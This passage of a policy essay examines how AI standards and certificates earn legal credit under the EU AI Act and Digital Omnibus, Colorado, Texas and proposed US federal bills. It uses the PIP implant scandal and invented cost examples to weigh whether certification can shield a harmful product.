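Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. For most of them, the provider assesses its own system. The lender described earlier built its own loan model, so it would check its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark. ISO would call this a first-party declaration. No outsider has to look at the 400 applications before the lender starts using the model, although an authority can ask for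 the documents later.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only uses in Annex III that can require an outside assessor, called a notified body because a national authority designates it and notifies the Commission. A provider of a biometric system may do its own assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications issued by the Commission, for the requirements on the system. EN 18286 doesn't qualify because it covers the organisation's quality management. Until the Commission cites the missing standards or issues substitutes, a provider preparing for the new rules should plan to use a notified body.

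AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure in that product's law. For the X-ray model, this is the EU's medical device law, which generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that the notified body must check the system and the quality management system against the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure.

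This assessment can go much deeper than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the data used to train and test the model. It can demand further tests, and if the vendor's tests are unsatisfactory, it must run its own where appropriate. If nothing else is enough, it can examine the trained model. The vendor also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the change is to a learning system and the vendor specified that change in advance.

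Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option only for manufacturers that have also applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the system. A management system certificate would not meet this condition either.

### The dates in the Digital Omnibus

According to the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt the AI standards. They missed that deadline by more than a year, and many countries were late in setting up their authorities. The Omnibus gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III and by a year for regulated products.

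| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
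| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and one sale is enough to qualify. If the X-ray vendor sells a single copy in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements.

Frequent retraining would probably end the exemption eventually, depending on what counts as a significant change. But the rule gives the vendor a reason not to change its model. If retraining on images from old scanners counted as significant, the vendor could keep the exemption only by leaving that fault unfixed.

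The postponement also shows a weakness in relying on standards. The duties that legislators set in 2024 will start later than planned, partly because private bodies had not finished the technical details.

### Colorado's defence and its repeal

American states have tried giving frameworks a different kind of legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt with discrimination by high-risk systems, and Dhiman notes that it recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence. The company has to prove such a defence, whereas under the EU presumption the authority has to disprove conformity.

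A certificate alone would not have satisfied the Colorado statute. The company also had to discover its violation, for example through user feedback, red teaming or an internal review, and cure it. If the lender's own testing had revealed that its model discriminated against women, it could have used the defence only after fixing the model, even if it had a certificate.

Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so companies can no longer cite the original defence. Sales brochures that still list it as a reason to get certified are out of date.

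### What Texas protects

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 presumably qualifies, although the statute doesn't name it. A company that discovers the violation through testing, including red teaming, can get the same protection without following any framework.

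The protection therefore mainly covers companies that look for their own faults. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

Few companies may need this protection, because the Texas law mainly forbids intentional misuse, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. An X-ray model that misses cancers by accident would probably not violate it, so the vendor would not need to cite its compliance with a framework. A patient's negligence claim would be separate from any case under the Texas law.

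Tying protection to the "latest version" also lets a federal agency change what a Texas company must do to keep that protection. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence in data-breach cases if they follow a recognised security framework, and it allows them a year to adapt when the framework is revised. The Texas law sets no such period, so a company could lose its protection soon after NIST publishes a new profile.

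### Frontier developers and the bills in Congress

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which the state passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a voluntary promise in the framework becomes enforceable once published.

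In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Omnibus notes that such codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. A developer that signs the code therefore gets less legal protection than a provider that follows a cited standard.

Congress is considering approaches that rely more on government examination. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. States could keep stricter laws.

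The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

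If the government did the evaluations, developers couldn't choose the most lenient auditor, as they can when they hire their own. Government evaluators would still face the limits of testing, and they would need enough skilled staff to keep up with new models. Keeping developers liable after they pass could help with faults the evaluators miss, because developers would have more reason to keep looking for problems than if passing ended their liability.

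### Certainty and uptake

The case for legal credit starts from the fact that the law is vague. The X-ray vendor can't know in advance what a court will count as an "appropriate" level of accuracy or "reasonable" care. If it follows a cited standard, it at least knows what to do and what records to keep. The European Commission expects harmonised standards to reduce the risk of legal challenges and help compliant developers compete.

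Small companies may gain the most from a common standard, since they can't afford to have lawyers and engineers interpret every article. Authorities also gain, because an inspector who knows EN 18286 can examine many providers against the same clauses instead of learning each provider's system.

Legal credit should also lead more companies to adopt a standard. If good management reduces failures, as the workplace injury data suggest it can, wider adoption could prevent some harm. But legal credit would attract companies that want only the credit. The evidence on ISO 14001 suggests that they would gain little from certification if they didn't put the standard into practice.

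### The objection from harmful products

Critics fear that a certificate for a company's procedures will protect a harmful product. The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how this can happen. PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and sold them with a CE mark. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that assessed PIP's quality system, made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance and never had the implants themselves inspected.

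In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits or examine devices, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The implant maker PIP's approval did not protect its founder from a fraud conviction, but it let the company keep selling implants while everyone involved could point to an approved quality system.

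Most AI vendors won't deceive their assessors as PIP did, but a vendor acting in good faith could still respond to the incentives that legal credit creates. Suppose retraining the X-ray model on images from old scanners costs $400,000, and not retraining it carries a 10% chance of a $6 million penalty. The expected penalty is $600,000, so retraining is cheaper. If a $100,000 certificate were a complete defence, the vendor would save $300,000 by buying the certificate instead of retraining the model.

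A presumption that authorities can rebut is less dangerous. If the authority proves the violation despite the certificate in a share *r* of cases, buying the certificate and skipping the retraining costs $100,000 + *r* × $600,000 on average. Retraining is cheaper only if *r* is more than one half. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises with others. A rebuttable presumption protects patients only if authorities have the staff and access to find out what the model does.

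Dhiman reports a related criticism, that the AI Act itself relies heavily on procedural conformity instead of continuing assessment of the system. This criticism applies more to the self-assessed uses in Annex III than to medical devices, where a notified body can test the model.

Others object to who writes the standards. Harmonised standards come from private bodies, and companies can more easily pay staff to attend years of meetings than patients' groups can. CEN and CENELEC have set up a task group to bring in more participants. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman nevertheless called for more openness about how the AI standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The process may soon change because the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation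 1025/2012*, 2026).

### Legal designs that answer the objection

After the PIP scandal, the EU changed its medical device law to require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. For the X-ray vendor, the equivalent would be a surprise test of the version that hospitals are running. Surprise testing deals with the objection most directly, because the approval depends partly on the product. However, visits may be five years apart, and a vendor could release dozens of software versions in that time.

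Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can order a provider to fix or withdraw a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act. A certificate doesn't exempt the provider from such an order.

Compensation can also be kept separate. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that the model was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. Following a harmonised standard is not a complete defence. The vendor in the earlier example would still face claims from patients even if the authority could never rebut the presumption, so it would save less by skipping the retraining.

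American courts have long taken a similar position on negligence. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, so following its usual practice did not rule out negligence.

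Another good feature of Colorado's original defence was that it required the vendor to find and cure the fault. The vendor couldn't save money by buying a certificate and skipping the retraining, because it couldn't use the defence until it had fixed the model. Fixing the model doesn't help the patient whose cancer it has already missed, so the defence is better suited to limiting a regulator's fines than to blocking compensation.

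Under these designs, a certificate can still count as evidence. If the patient sues, the vendor could cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to support its claim that it had a procedure for handling complaints from hospitals. The patient's lawyer could then ask for the complaints about old scanners and find out what the vendor did with them.
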